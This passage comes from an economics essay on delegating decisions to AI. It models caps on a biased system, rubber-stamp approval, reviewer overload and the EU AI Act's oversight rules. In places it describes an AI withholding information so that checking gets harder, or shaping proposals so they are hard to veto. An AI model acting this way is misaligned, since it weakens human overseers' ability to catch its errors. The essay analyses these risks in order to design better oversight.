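When the right action can take only a few values, a list of permitted actions can remove the effect of the bias completely. An example in *Random Cap* fits the shoe shops. Suppose the right budget is €40,000 in a quiet week and €90,000 in a busy one, the two are equally likely, and the system's target is always €10,000 too high. The owner permits only those two budgets. In a quiet week the system's target is €50,000, which is closer to €40,000 than to €90,000, so it chooses €40,000. In a busy week it chooses €90,000. She loses nothing, whereas the best cap would still let it spend €50,000 in quiet weeks, for an expected loss of 0.005. A list of the right actions works as long as neighbouring actions are more than twice the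 bias apart.

Good lists are harder to find when there are many possible actions and the bias follows no simple pattern. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) reports that choosing the best list is computationally hard in general, but that under a condition on the direction of the bias, a simple threshold rule achieves at least half of what the best list would.

When a system makes several decisions, the owner can limit the total instead of each one. Suppose it sets budgets for two shops, and its bias is to spend €50,000 too much on each. Separate limits would leave it no discretion. But if she gives it exactly €100,000 to divide, it can't overspend overall, and because it is equally biased towards both shops, its bias doesn't favour either, so it will give more to the shop that needs more. Her loss per shop falls from 0.083 to 0.042. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional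 World* (2022) finds that such a shared budget is the best possible arrangement when the bias is this large.

### When the permitted range should have gaps

A list is an extreme case of a set with gaps. Whether gaps help depends on how the right action varies and on how the agent responds to it.

In the baseline model, forbidding budgets in the middle of the range hurts the owner. Suppose she rules out budgets between €40,000 and €60,000. When the system's ideal budget falls in that band, the system chooses the nearer limit. This lowers the budget as often as it raises it, so the system still overspends by €10,000 on average, but the budget follows the facts less closely. The owner's expected loss in those weeks rises from 0.010 to 0.013.

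If small budgets were much more common than large ones, the system would move down more often than up, and the gap would reduce the average overspend. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) uses a condition that rules this out. With a constant bias b, a single interval is optimal if the probability density of the right action never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. For a bias of €10,000, the density can fall by at most about 63% for each extra €10,000. A smaller bias makes the condition easier to meet.

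Gaps in the permitted range can also help when an agent reacts too weakly to what it knows. For example, a cautious system might always stay near the middle, spending €40,000 when the right budget is zero and €60,000 when it is €100,000. With full discretion, the owner's loss is 0.053. If she permits only €25,000 and €75,000, the system picks the lower figure whenever the right budget is below €50,000 and the higher figure otherwise, and her loss drops to 0.021. Similarly, an AI that gave nearly every essay a middling grade might be more useful if it could only mark essays as weak or strong.

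Melumad and Shibano studied agents like this in 1991. According to Ball and Gao's summary of their result, a single interval is best if the bias changes little with the state, but a set of two points is best if the bias changes enough.

A test by Alonso and Matouschek covers both reasons for a gap. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates it in terms of the "backward bias". The backward bias at a state θ is the probability that the state is θ or lower, multiplied by the amount by which the agent's ideal action at θ exceeds the principal's average ideal action over those states. If its graph curves upwards throughout, the best set of actions to allow is either a single action or an interval.

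In the baseline model, the backward bias is bθ + θ²/2, which always curves upwards. For a cautious system that moves its budget by k when the right budget moves by 1, the backward bias is (1 − k)θ/2 + (k − ½)θ². When k is below one half, this curves downwards, and allowing only the two permitted figures works better than full discretion. In the example, k is 0.2.

In their original form, both of these tests assume squared losses. Amador and Bagwell extend the analysis to other kinds of loss. They also consider letting an agent take certain actions only after a burdensome procedure, such as extra paperwork, and identify conditions under which a plain interval is still best.

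### Should the most closely aligned system get the most discretion?

The ally principle holds that an agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, call it an axiom of institutional design that theories of delegation in public law universally assume. The baseline model supports the principle, because as the bias b falls, the best cap, 1 − b, rises and the owner's loss falls. But Gersen and Vermeule argue that in many historical cases the reverse is true.

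The principle that a closer ally should get more discretion can fail mildly when there are only a few possible states. In the example with two right budgets, the owner would permit the same two figures whether the system overspent by €5,000 or €20,000, so the less biased system gets no more discretion and serves her no better. Anesi and Seidmann show that with finitely many states and an intermediate bias, the principle fails for small changes in the bias, although their optimal sets approach Holmström's as the number of states grows.

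A more surprising exception arises when the agent has to find out the facts for itself. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out ignorant of the state and chooses how much effort to put into learning it. More effort makes success more likely, but the agent dislikes effort and the principal can't observe it. An agent that learns nothing will take the action it thinks best on average, so the principal can encourage effort by forbidding that action and those close to it. In the uniform case, the best set of permitted actions has such a gap for every bias up to 0.25, no matter how much the agent dislikes effort.

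If the agent is unbiased, the gap also hurts the owner whenever the agent fails to learn, because it forbids the agent's fallback of €50,000, which is what she would choose if she knew nothing. If the agent has a bias of €4,000, its fallback is €54,000. She can then forbid everything between €50,000 and €58,000, and an agent that has learned nothing will settle for €50,000, which suits her. A small bias therefore lets her punish ignorance with less harm to herself, and for a range of learning costs she prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

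The effect is small. In Ball and Gao's main example, the ideal bias never exceeds about 0.045. At one learning cost close to where the benefit peaks, replacing an unbiased agent with the ideally biased one helps the principal about as much as removing a bias of 0.027 from a fully informed agent. By the formula for capped delegation, this gain is about 0.0007, less than 1% of the loss from deciding alone.

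*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for differences of opinion. In its simplest example, a president must appoint a minister to choose between two policies. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the first policy is right. Everyone gains 1 if the minister chooses correctly, but the minister loses, say, 0.3 if he investigates which policy is right. A minister who shared her view would expect investigating to gain him only 0.2 before subtracting that loss, so he would choose the first policy without investigating. A minister who considered the two equally likely to be right would expect to gain 0.5, so he would investigate and choose correctly every time. By her own estimate, the president therefore gains more by appointing the minister who disagrees with her (1 rather than 0.8).

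In Ilinov and colleagues' full model, where experts can choose exactly what to learn, disagreement also distorts the decision. The best expert then leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly. They show that differences in preferences can produce the same outcome as differences in belief, and that choosing such an expert typically works better than restricting his options.

Neither paper tests AI systems, and the reasoning probably doesn't apply to most of them. Both results require that the agent alone bears the cost of learning. If the president also bore the minister's cost of 0.3, she would not want him to investigate, because she expects to gain only 0.2 from it. The shop owner usually does bear the cost, since she pays for the computing her system uses. She can also tell it to read the stock data before it sets a budget and check its logs to see that it did, whereas a human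 adviser's private effort is much harder to demand or verify.

The argument could apply again if a developer penalised long searches during training, because the system might then limit its effort. It could also apply to a vendor that charges a flat monthly fee and saves money when its system does less work. Even then, the owner would do better to forbid the lazy answer than to look for a more biased system, because the ideal bias is worth so little. The ally principle is a sensible starting point for AI as far as learning effort is concerned.

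### When the principal has no reliable prior

The best cap depends on how likely each budget is to be the right one. An owner who has just entered a new market, or who gives an AI a kind of task that no one has given it before, may have no good basis for estimating these probabilities. *Delegation without Priors* studies a principal who knows only the range of possible states and chooses the rule that minimizes her expected loss in the worst state.

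If she has to announce one fixed set, a cap no longer helps her. With any set that lets the system respond to the facts, its overspending causes her a loss of at least b² in some state. Full discretion never causes a larger loss than b², so it is the best fixed rule when the bias is at most 0.5. When the bias is larger, she should allow only €50,000, which limits her worst loss to 0.25.

She can do better by choosing the set at random. Suppose the system overspends by €50,000. With probability one third, she fixes the budget at €25,000, and otherwise she lets the system choose anything from €50,000 to €100,000. The fixed budget works badly when the right budget is high and the range works badly when it is low, so mixing them reduces her worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. When a principal has a reliable prior, randomising usually gains her nothing in models with squared losses and a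 constant bias.

The best random rule has a default action, a hurdle and an interval with random limits. The default is always available, and it is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

The rule always forbids everything between a₀ and 2b − a₀. The principal sometimes lets the system choose from an interval above that gap, with lower and upper limits drawn at random, and sometimes allows it only the default.

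With a bias of 0.4, the default is about €35,500 and the gap extends to about €44,500. If the right budget is zero, the system's ideal is €40,000, halfway between the default and the top of the gap, so it stays at the default. Without the gap, it would move up at once. As the right budget rises, the system's ideal rises too, until crossing the gap becomes worthwhile. The random lower limit changes how hard it is to leave the default, and how far the system can then go depends on the random upper limit.

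The owner could run this as an approval procedure. She first announces the lower limit she has drawn. The system then either keeps the default or asks for more. If it asks, a lottery decides whether it gets the interval or must return to the default. *Delegation without Priors* compares this with how firms approve large investments, where a project must clear a hurdle before managers can commit serious money to it.

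| Bias | Default action | Width of the gap | Worst loss with full discretion | Worst loss with the random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1000 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.2438 | 0.0124 | 0.0625 | 0.0594 |
| 0.40 | 0.3554 | 0.0893 | 0.1600 | 0.1263 |
| 0.50 | 0.4080 | 0.1839 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 |

The rule is worth considering only when the bias is large. If an owner's system overspends by €10,000, the gap would be about €1 wide and the improvement too small to notice.

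The random rule limits the worst loss, but it can do worse on average. If the bias is 0.4 and every budget is equally likely to be the right one, the random rule's average loss is about 0.116, compared with 0.075 for the best cap and 0.083 for a flat budget. The cap's worst loss is 0.16, though, so an owner who can't trust any estimate of the odds might still prefer the random rule.

The most useful result for AI systems may be that the principal doesn't need to know the exact size of the bias. If she knows only that it is upward and no larger than some limit, her best rule is the one she would use if the bias equaled that limit. This holds even if the bias varies with the state in ways she can't predict, but the limit must be reliable.

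The rule is simpler when the principal knows a little more. *Random Cap* studies a principal who knows the average state but not how states vary around it. When the average is larger than the bias, she should draw a cap at random, announce it and let the agent choose freely below it. This guarantees her a strictly better result than any fixed cap, and she doesn't need a default or a gap. If the bias is larger, the caps should be lower on average and more spread out.

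Both papers consider a single decision. A system that sets a budget every week might learn to postpone spending until it draws a generous limit, which would reduce the benefit.

### Limits that give users a reason to misstate what they want

So far the system has known the facts without being told, but many AI agents depend on a user's description of what she wants, and a limit on the agent can give her a reason to misstate it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) describes a trilemma in which a limit can't change what honest users get, keep their best outcome within reach and keep honesty their best policy all at once. If the limit moves an agent away from the best action it could have taken for an honest user, and a different request would still produce that action, she gains by making the different request. For example, in an auction where the best bid is half of what an item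 is worth to the bidder, an agent that may bid only 40% of the stated value gives her a reason to overstate the value by a quarter. Dube had 25 commercial language models bid on a client's behalf and then reduced their higher bids by a formula. With every model, clients could have gained by exaggerating. The experiment imposed this limit from outside, so it does not show that safety training has the same effect. It does suggest that the kind of limit matters. A filter that alters a model's answer after it has chosen can reward a reworded request, while a model that picks the best of the permitted actions gives users no reason to lie, although they lose whatever the limit forbids.

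## Who really decides when a human must approve what the AI proposes?

An organisation can also let an AI propose anything and require a person to approve each proposal. That person has formal authority over every decision, but her real authority may be much smaller. Aghion and Tirole's model can be used to calculate how much smaller.

### Counting who decides

Suppose a company's AI agent proposes a supplier for each order, and a purchasing manager must approve the order before it goes out. The many possible suppliers look alike until someone investigates, and some are so bad that placing no order, which is worth zero, is better than picking one at random. The manager learns what the suppliers are worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The AI learns this with probability e, independently of whether she does.

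The best supplier for the company is worth B to it. The AI may favour a different one, perhaps because its vendor trained it to put fast delivery first. On average, the AI's favourite gives the company a share α of B. The company's favourite gives the AI a share β of the most it could get by its own measure, and α and β are called the congruence parameters.

If the manager has formal authority and knows the suppliers, she picks the company's favourite. If only the AI knows them, she approves its proposal, because αB is better than nothing. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the company expects to gain

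EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the AI has formal authority, its favourite goes through whenever it knows the suppliers, and the manager's knowledge helps only when the AI has none. The company then expects

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

Now suppose the manager knows the suppliers for 20% of orders and the AI knows them for 90%. She decides those 20%. The AI decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to order anything. She signs every order, but the AI has real authority in 72% of cases. This figure assumes that what she knows is independent of what the AI knows. It would be 70% if she knew only about suppliers the AI also knew about, and 80% if her knowledge covered all of the AI's gaps.

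With B at €100 and α at 0.8, the company gains €77.60 per order when the manager has formal authority and €74 when the AI has it. The difference of €3.60, which is Ee(1 − α)B, comes entirely from orders where both know the suppliers and prefer different ones, because formal authority changes nothing in any other case. Deimen and Szalay describe a model in which the informed side gets its way whoever has formal authority, because the other side takes the informed side's advice at face value.

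Keeping the right to overrule can't hurt the company in this calculation, because E and e are fixed. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, both sides choose how hard to investigate, and an agent tries harder when nobody can overrule him.

### When approving unchecked proposals makes sense

Rubber-stamping, or approving orders without checking them, is usually the right thing to do here. If the manager refused every order she had not checked herself, the company would gain €20 per order instead of €77.60.

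This depends on an assumption that Aghion and Tirole state openly, which is that the AI's favourite is at worst useless to the company. Suppose instead that α is the chance that the AI and the company favour the same supplier, and that the wrong supplier costs the company L. Approving an unchecked proposal then makes sense only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L, or

α > L/(B + L).

If a bad order costs €100, the AI has to be right more than half the time. If a bad change to the company's customer database would cost €10,000, the AI has to be right more than 99% of the time. A manager who approves office supplies without looking saves everyone time, but she should refuse database changes she hasn't checked.

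Rubber-stamping also does harm when other people mistake the signature for an independent check. In the example, 18 out of 100 orders have the AI proposing a supplier the company would not want. The manager stops 3.6 of these and signs the other 14.4. A director who assumed she had checked every order would greatly overestimate how much protection her approval gives.

The AI may also have reason to make checking harder. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent with background information that would make it easier for his boss to investigate. If he shares it, she is more likely to choose her own favourite option, which gives him a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his. If she stays ignorant, he gets his own favourite with probability e, so he shares the information only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, the AI would serve its own objectives better by withholding the information unless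 the company's favourite served them more than 90% as well as its own. A company can respond by refusing to consider any proposal without the underlying data.

### Overload and urgency

Suppose the manager has time to investigate 20 orders a day, however many arrive.

| Orders per day | Share she decides | Share the AI decides | Unwanted proposals she stops per day | Unwanted proposals she approves per day |
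|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 54% | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 20% | 72% | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 10% | 81% | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| 400 | 5% | 85.5% | 3.6 | 68.4 |

She does the same useful work in every row, but the number of bad orders she signs rises from about 5 to 68. AI systems make this kind of overload likely because they can produce proposals much faster than a person can check them.

Improving the AI also weakens the manager's reason to check. In the model, finding out about the suppliers is worth (1 − αe)B to the company. With α at 0.8, that value falls from €60 to €28 as e rises from 0.5 to 0.9. She would be right to check less, although the remaining errors might then go unnoticed for longer.

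Aghion and Tirole find that overloading a manager has a benefit when her subordinates are human. If she has too many people to supervise, she can't interfere much, so they have more reason to take the initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always overloads its managers to some extent. This argument fails for an AI agent that is equally thorough in researching every order, however busy the manager is.

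Urgency has a similar effect to overload. Suppose an approved project earns a steady profit until it becomes obsolete, and each hour of checking gives the manager a 10% chance of finding the best option. With α at 0.8, waiting another hour costs 0.8 of an hour's full profit. If she finds the best option, she gains 0.2 of an hour's profit for every hour that remains. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 40 hours remain, so she should immediately approve a project that will be obsolete tomorrow. If a bad project could do serious damage, though, the short deadline would be a reason to turn it down.

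When actions are reversible, the company could let the AI act first and have the manager intervene later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. If reversing an order costs €50, she would cancel one that was losing the company €200 and leave one that was losing €20. This would let her spend her limited time on the most expensive mistakes, but it doesn't work for payments that nobody can recover.

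### Measuring how often a reviewer catches bad proposals

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates. They warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, since a subordinate may not propose what he expects her to reject.

The count of overruled proposals can mislead even without self-censorship. The manager who knows the suppliers for 20% of orders overrules the AI in 3.6% of cases when α is 0.8. A manager who knew them for 80% of orders would overrule it just as often if α were 0.95. The first manager approves an unwanted proposal in 14.4% of orders and the second in 0.9%. A low rate of overruling can therefore mean either that the AI makes few unwanted proposals or that the manager seldom knows enough to recognize them.

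An organisation can separate the two by mixing known bad proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewer stops. It needs a fair number of them, because even if she caught 10 out of 50, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The planted errors must also resemble the ones the AI really makes, or the test will measure how well she spots obvious mistakes.

Ordinary experience is a poor substitute for this test. Hila describes users who rely on an AI as long as enough of its output seems accurate, and who change their approach when they come to think it unreliable. But a reviewer can react only to errors she notices. In the example, the AI gets 18% of orders wrong but she notices errors in only 3.6%, so her inattention makes its error rate look one-fifth as high as it is.

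### Why a right of veto can backfire

The purchasing manager can choose another supplier when she knows of a better one. Many approvers have only a veto, so they must either accept a proposal or fall back on some default. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, even though she need never use it, because the agent changes his proposals to avoid being vetoed.

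Suppose the shoe-shop owner, whose system always aims to spend €10,000 too much, can accept or reject its budget, and rejection means repeating last year's €40,000. In a week when the right budget is €45,000, the system aims for €55,000. If it proposed that, she could work out the right figure and would reject the proposal, because €40,000 is closer. The system does better by proposing €60,000 in every week when the right budget is between €40,000 and €60,000. She can then infer only that the right budget averages €50,000. Since €40,000 and €60,000 are equally far from that, she has no reason to reject. She still overspends by €10,000 on average, but the budget follows the facts less closely than if she had let the system set it.

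The principal's expected loss in this equilibrium is b² + 4b³/3, or 0.0113, compared with 0.0100 under full delegation. Dessein compared delegation with this equilibrium because it was the most informative one then known. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, proved that no equilibrium is more informative when the default is in the middle of the range. They also found a less informative equilibrium in which the principal does exactly as well as under delegation, so at this size of bias the veto increases her expected loss slightly or not at all.

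Her loss depends heavily on the default. If rejection meant no advertising at all, her loss in the most informative equilibrium would be 0.0107. If rejection meant spending €90,000, the system would propose its ideal budget or €90,000, whichever was lower, and her loss would fall to 0.0087, the same as with the best cap. Mylovanov (2004) proves a general version of this in *Veto-Based Delegation*: a principal who chooses the right default can use a veto to reach any outcome in which the agent has no reason to misreport. In practice, she may not be able to choose the default, because rejecting an AI's proposal often means that nothing happens.

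A veto is clearly useful when the conflict is extreme. With a bias of 0.4, the owner loses 0.160 under full delegation. If she has a veto and a default of €50,000, her expected loss is at most 0.083, because she accepts only proposals she expects to be better than the default.

*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that, even for smaller conflicts, a veto is better than delegation if it stops the agent from proposing low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. This is the opposite of Dessein's conclusion. Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement to assumptions about which states are likely. In the shoe-shop example, if the right budget were nearly always between €30,000 and €40,000, the system would settle for the €40,000 default in those weeks. The owner's loss would then be about 0.003 instead of 0.010.

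All of this assumes the AI anticipates rejection. If the system proposed its ideal budget every week, the owner could reject it whenever €40,000 was closer to the right figure, and her loss would be 0.0087. The language models in *Truthful AI Advisors*, described earlier, mostly behaved this way, though nothing in that experiment rewarded them for being vague. Human approval is therefore safer with a system that doesn't adapt to it. A developer who trains a system on past approvals and rejections may teach it to make proposals that are harder to refuse.

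An approver who knows what she wants can also ask for several options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who is unsure what the veto holder wants and may offer her a menu. Under reasonable conditions, his best menu contains everything between the status quo and his own ideal, and she often gets exactly what she wants. But this works because she can judge the options herself. An uninformed manager choosing among ten suppliers would still have to ask the AI which was best.

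### Promises not to overrule

In the baseline model, the principal never takes back a decision she has delegated, but a real boss can overrule her subordinates. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that she can therefore delegate only informally, through a promise she keeps because she would lose more later by breaking it than she would gain now.

Suppose the shoe-shop owner has promised to accept the system's budgets. In any week she could subtract €10,000 to get the right budget and avoid a loss of 0.010. But the system would then give only vague figures, as it would if they were merely advice, and she would lose 0.031 instead of 0.010 in every later week. She should keep her promise if she weights next week at least 0.010/0.031, or about a third, as much as this week. With a bias of 0.2, this threshold rises to about two thirds, so promises are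 harder to keep when interests are further apart.

A human subordinate can punish a broken promise by keeping quiet or losing interest. Many AI systems would carry on as before, so the owner could correct every budget and would have no reason to promise otherwise. The promise matters if the vendor retrains the system on her corrections or the system remembers them and adjusts.

The owner can make the promise firmer by removing the approval step from the software, so that budgets take effect before anyone sees them. But whoever can put the step back still has formal authority.

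Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters. A company could write this into its approval rules by letting an AI place small orders without approval and sending only the large ones to the manager, which would also reduce her overload.

### When the AI narrows what the manager sees

Besides having to judge proposals that suit the AI's own objective, a manager may find that the AI won't recommend certain options even when her circumstances call for them. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park tested this with 20 business decisions. Each offered one option that fitted the values AI vendors say they train for, such as safety and honesty, and another that favoured profit or efficiency. In one decision, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either halt production to find the source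 or carry on and monitor it.

Park put each decision to four models, first neutrally and then with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. He collected 50 answers for each version, or 4,000 per model. Two of the models were the same Llama system before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so differences between them show the effect of that training. The table counts only decisions where the model favoured the vendor-approved option in the neutral version. A reversal means that, under pressure, the model chose that option in fewer than half of its answers.

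| Model | Decisions where it first favoured the vendor-approved option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before assistant training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama after assistant training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

GPT and Claude never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on decisions that affected third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. A company's choice between these vendors therefore affects which recommendations its managers are likely to see.

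In a second test, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority across eight business decisions. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. The trained version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Its rankings were about as lopsided, but they favoured different groups.

The first Llama comparison probably exaggerates the effect on flexibility. Before training, the model chose the vendor-approved option only 58% of the time on the ten decisions that counted, so a small push was enough to reverse that preference. The pressure was also mild, since the prompts described a difficult situation but didn't tell the model that the firm had already settled its priorities. And many people would want an AI to stand firm on contaminated food.

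The experiment included no human managers, so it can't show how often one would have followed the AI. The question included both options, so a manager who understood the decision could have picked either. The narrowing matters when she relies on the AI's judgement, as she did in 72% of cases in the purchasing example. In those cases the vendor has some real authority over the company's decisions but no formal role in them. Park calls this stacked delegation, in which the company delegates to a system whose limits another firm has set and can change with the next update.

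### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

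For the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The powers to disregard, reverse and stop give the overseer formal authority. The requirements on understanding, interpretation and training are meant to give her real authority as well, by raising the chance that she knows when the system is wrong, which is E in the model. But the Act doesn't specify how high E must be. It sets no minimum detection rate, no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, and it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

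The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of two reviewers independently had a 20% chance of knowing the right answer, the chance that at least one knew it would be 36%, and the share of cases the AI decided would fall from 72% to 58%. That gain could disappear if each reviewer left the work to the other. Aghion and Tirole find this kind of free-riding when several owners share the returns from a project: unless the burden of checking rises very steeply with effort, adding owners makes it less likely that any of them is informed.

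For recruitment, one overseer is enough. An employer could give a recruiter training, clear explanations and full power to reject the AI's recommendations, then send her 400 applications a day. If she had time to look into 20 of them, the AI would decide 85.5% of the cases, as in the last row of the overload table. She would have formal authority, but whether the employer had met the Act's standard would depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively".

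## Does giving an AI authority make the people around it try less?

In the purchasing example, the manager knew the suppliers for a fixed 20% of orders. In practice that share depends on how hard she looks, and she may not look as hard if the AI will decide anyway. In Aghion and Tirole's original model, human subordinates tried harder when nobody could overrule them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts that model to a company that must choose whether an employee or an AI decides. In this version the AI pursues the company's interests but doesn't always find an answer, and the human employee is biased.

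Suppose the company switches to an AI that looks only for the supplier that is best for the company. It finds that supplier with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. The manager, who prefers suppliers who are pleasant to deal with, can also investigate. She learns what the suppliers are worth with probability e, which rises with her effort. This swaps the notation of the last section, where E was the manager's chance of knowing and e was the AI's. Her favourite supplier gives the company a share α of B, the most it could gain. The company's favourite gives her a share β of b, the most she could gain. As before, placing no order is better than picking a supplier at random.

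### How hard the manager looks

For simplicity, let b and B both equal 1, and let the manager's effort e subtract e²/2 from her payoff. The amount subtracted rises at a rate equal to e, so each further increase in effort subtracts more than the last.

If she has the final say, learning about the suppliers gets her 1. Without that knowledge she would take the AI's recommendation whenever it had one, which gives her β with probability E. Learning is therefore worth 1 − Eβ to her, and she raises her effort until

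e = 1 − Eβ.

If the AI has the final say, its choice goes through whenever it has one, so what she learns matters only when the AI has found nothing. Her effort is then

e = 1 − E.

When E and β are both 0.5, she learns about the suppliers 75% of the time if she decides and 50% if the AI decides. Athey and colleagues describe the second case as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Her effort falls in both cases as the AI gets better, so keeping her authority doesn't fully protect against this.

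### When the AI should have the final say

The company's expected gain is eα + (1 − e)E if the manager decides and E + (1 − E)eα if the AI decides, where e is the manager's effort, given by the formula for each case. Without the AI, she would investigate until she was certain, and the company would gain α.

| Company's share from the manager's favourite (α) | Manager decides | AI decides | No AI |
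|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.650 | 0.600 |

The AI makes the better choice whenever it has one, but if the manager's taste is close enough to the company's, her extra effort is worth more. Subtracting one gain from the other shows that the AI should decide when

(1 − E)α × (effort if the AI decides) > (α − E) × (effort if the manager decides).

This always holds if E is at least α, because even a manager who always knew the suppliers would then bring in no more than the AI does by itself. In the example, the two arrangements are equally good when α is 0.75.

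The answer also depends on how strongly effort responds to incentives. Athey and colleagues consider costs of the form e^(1+γ)/(1 + γ), where a higher γ makes effort less responsive. The manager's effort when she decides, divided by her effort when the AI decides, is then

((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ).

In the example, this ratio is 1.5 when γ is 1 and about 1.22 when γ is 2. With α at 0.8, the manager should decide only if the ratio is above 1.33, so the company should switch to AI authority when γ is 2, where her effort is less responsive. The January 2020 working paper inverts the ratio and uses γ instead of 1/γ as the exponent. That version would make AI authority better in every case, which conflicts with the paper's formulas for effort.

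### Why a better AI can leave the company worse off

When α is 0.8, the company does best without an AI, even though the available AI is free and finds the best supplier half the time. The next table shows results for different levels of AI reliability, with everything else kept the same.

| AI's chance of finding the best supplier (E) | Manager's effort if she decides | Company's gain | Manager's effort if the AI decides | Company's gain |
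|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.731 | 0.75 | 0.700 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.781 | 0.25 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

A mediocre AI does the most damage, because it discourages the manager without replacing her. The company should use an AI only if E is above 0.75, and should then let the AI decide.

This result depends on the manager being very diligent. When she works alone, she investigates until she is certain, so an AI can't improve the outcome much but can make it much worse. If her favourite supplier were worth only half as much to her (b = 0.5), she would learn about the suppliers only half the time without an AI, and the company would gain 0.4. Adding an AI with E at 0.5 would raise the gain to 0.613 if she decided and 0.600 if the AI did. A company that worries about effort should therefore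 first find out how much its staff investigate without an AI.

### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should have the final say and by whether the company should want the best system it can get.

| | AI decides | Human decides |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants a better AI | Replacement | Augmentation |
| The company wants a worse AI | Unreliable | Antagonistic |

A replacement AI is so reliable that the manager's effort hardly matters, as in the last row of the previous table. An augmentation AI helps a well-aligned human whose effort doesn't fall much, as in the example with b at 0.5.

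Whether a deliberately unreliable AI can be worthwhile depends on how the manager's effort responds to the AI's reliability. With the cost functions used so far, the company's gain either rises steadily with reliability or falls and then rises, so its best choice is either the most reliable AI available or none. An intermediate level can be best if effort is all or nothing. Suppose the manager either reads a supplier's file, at a cost of 0.2, and learns everything, or doesn't read it and learns nothing. If the AI has the final say, she reads the file only if the AI fails at least 20% of the time. With E and α both at 0.8, the company gains 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. With E at 0.9, she stops reading and the company gains only 0.9. Without her reading, the company would need E above 0.96 to do better than it did with E at 0.8.

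An antagonistic AI motivates the manager to investigate by recommending suppliers she dislikes. Suppose b is 0.9 and she has the final say. With an AI that recommends the company's favourite half the time, the company gains 0.703, slightly less than the 0.720 it would gain with no AI. If the AI instead recommended suppliers worth 0.8 to the company and almost nothing to her, she would investigate as hard as she would without an AI, to avoid its suggestions, and the company could still use those suggestions when she found nothing. The company would then gain about 0.76.

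Athey gives a more realistic case in an article by Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school. Some hiring managers favour applicants who resemble them. An AI trained on their past decisions would copy this preference, so they would be content to leave the work to it. The antagonistic system here is an unbiased AI, which would annoy the managers and lead them to read every application so they could argue for the people they prefer. Athey points out that this extra effort doesn't help an owner who wants less biased hiring, but letting the AI overrule the managers would leave them unmotivated.

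Having the AI go first is a simpler remedy than using a worse AI. Much of the problem arises because the manager in the model chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI has found anything. If the AI went first and passed on only the orders it could not settle, she would know that her work mattered on every one of them. In the main example, with E at 0.5 and α at 0.8, she would investigate those orders fully and the company would gain 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is better than any result in the first table. This works only if the AI can detect when it has failed, because an AI that confidently recommends the wrong supplier won't pass the order on.

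Athey and colleagues look only at who decides. Their model leaves out monitoring and incentives such as pay, job design and patterns of communication. A company that can reward a manager for thorough research, or check whether she opened the supplier's file, has less reason to degrade its AI.

### Designing an algorithm for someone who will use it differently

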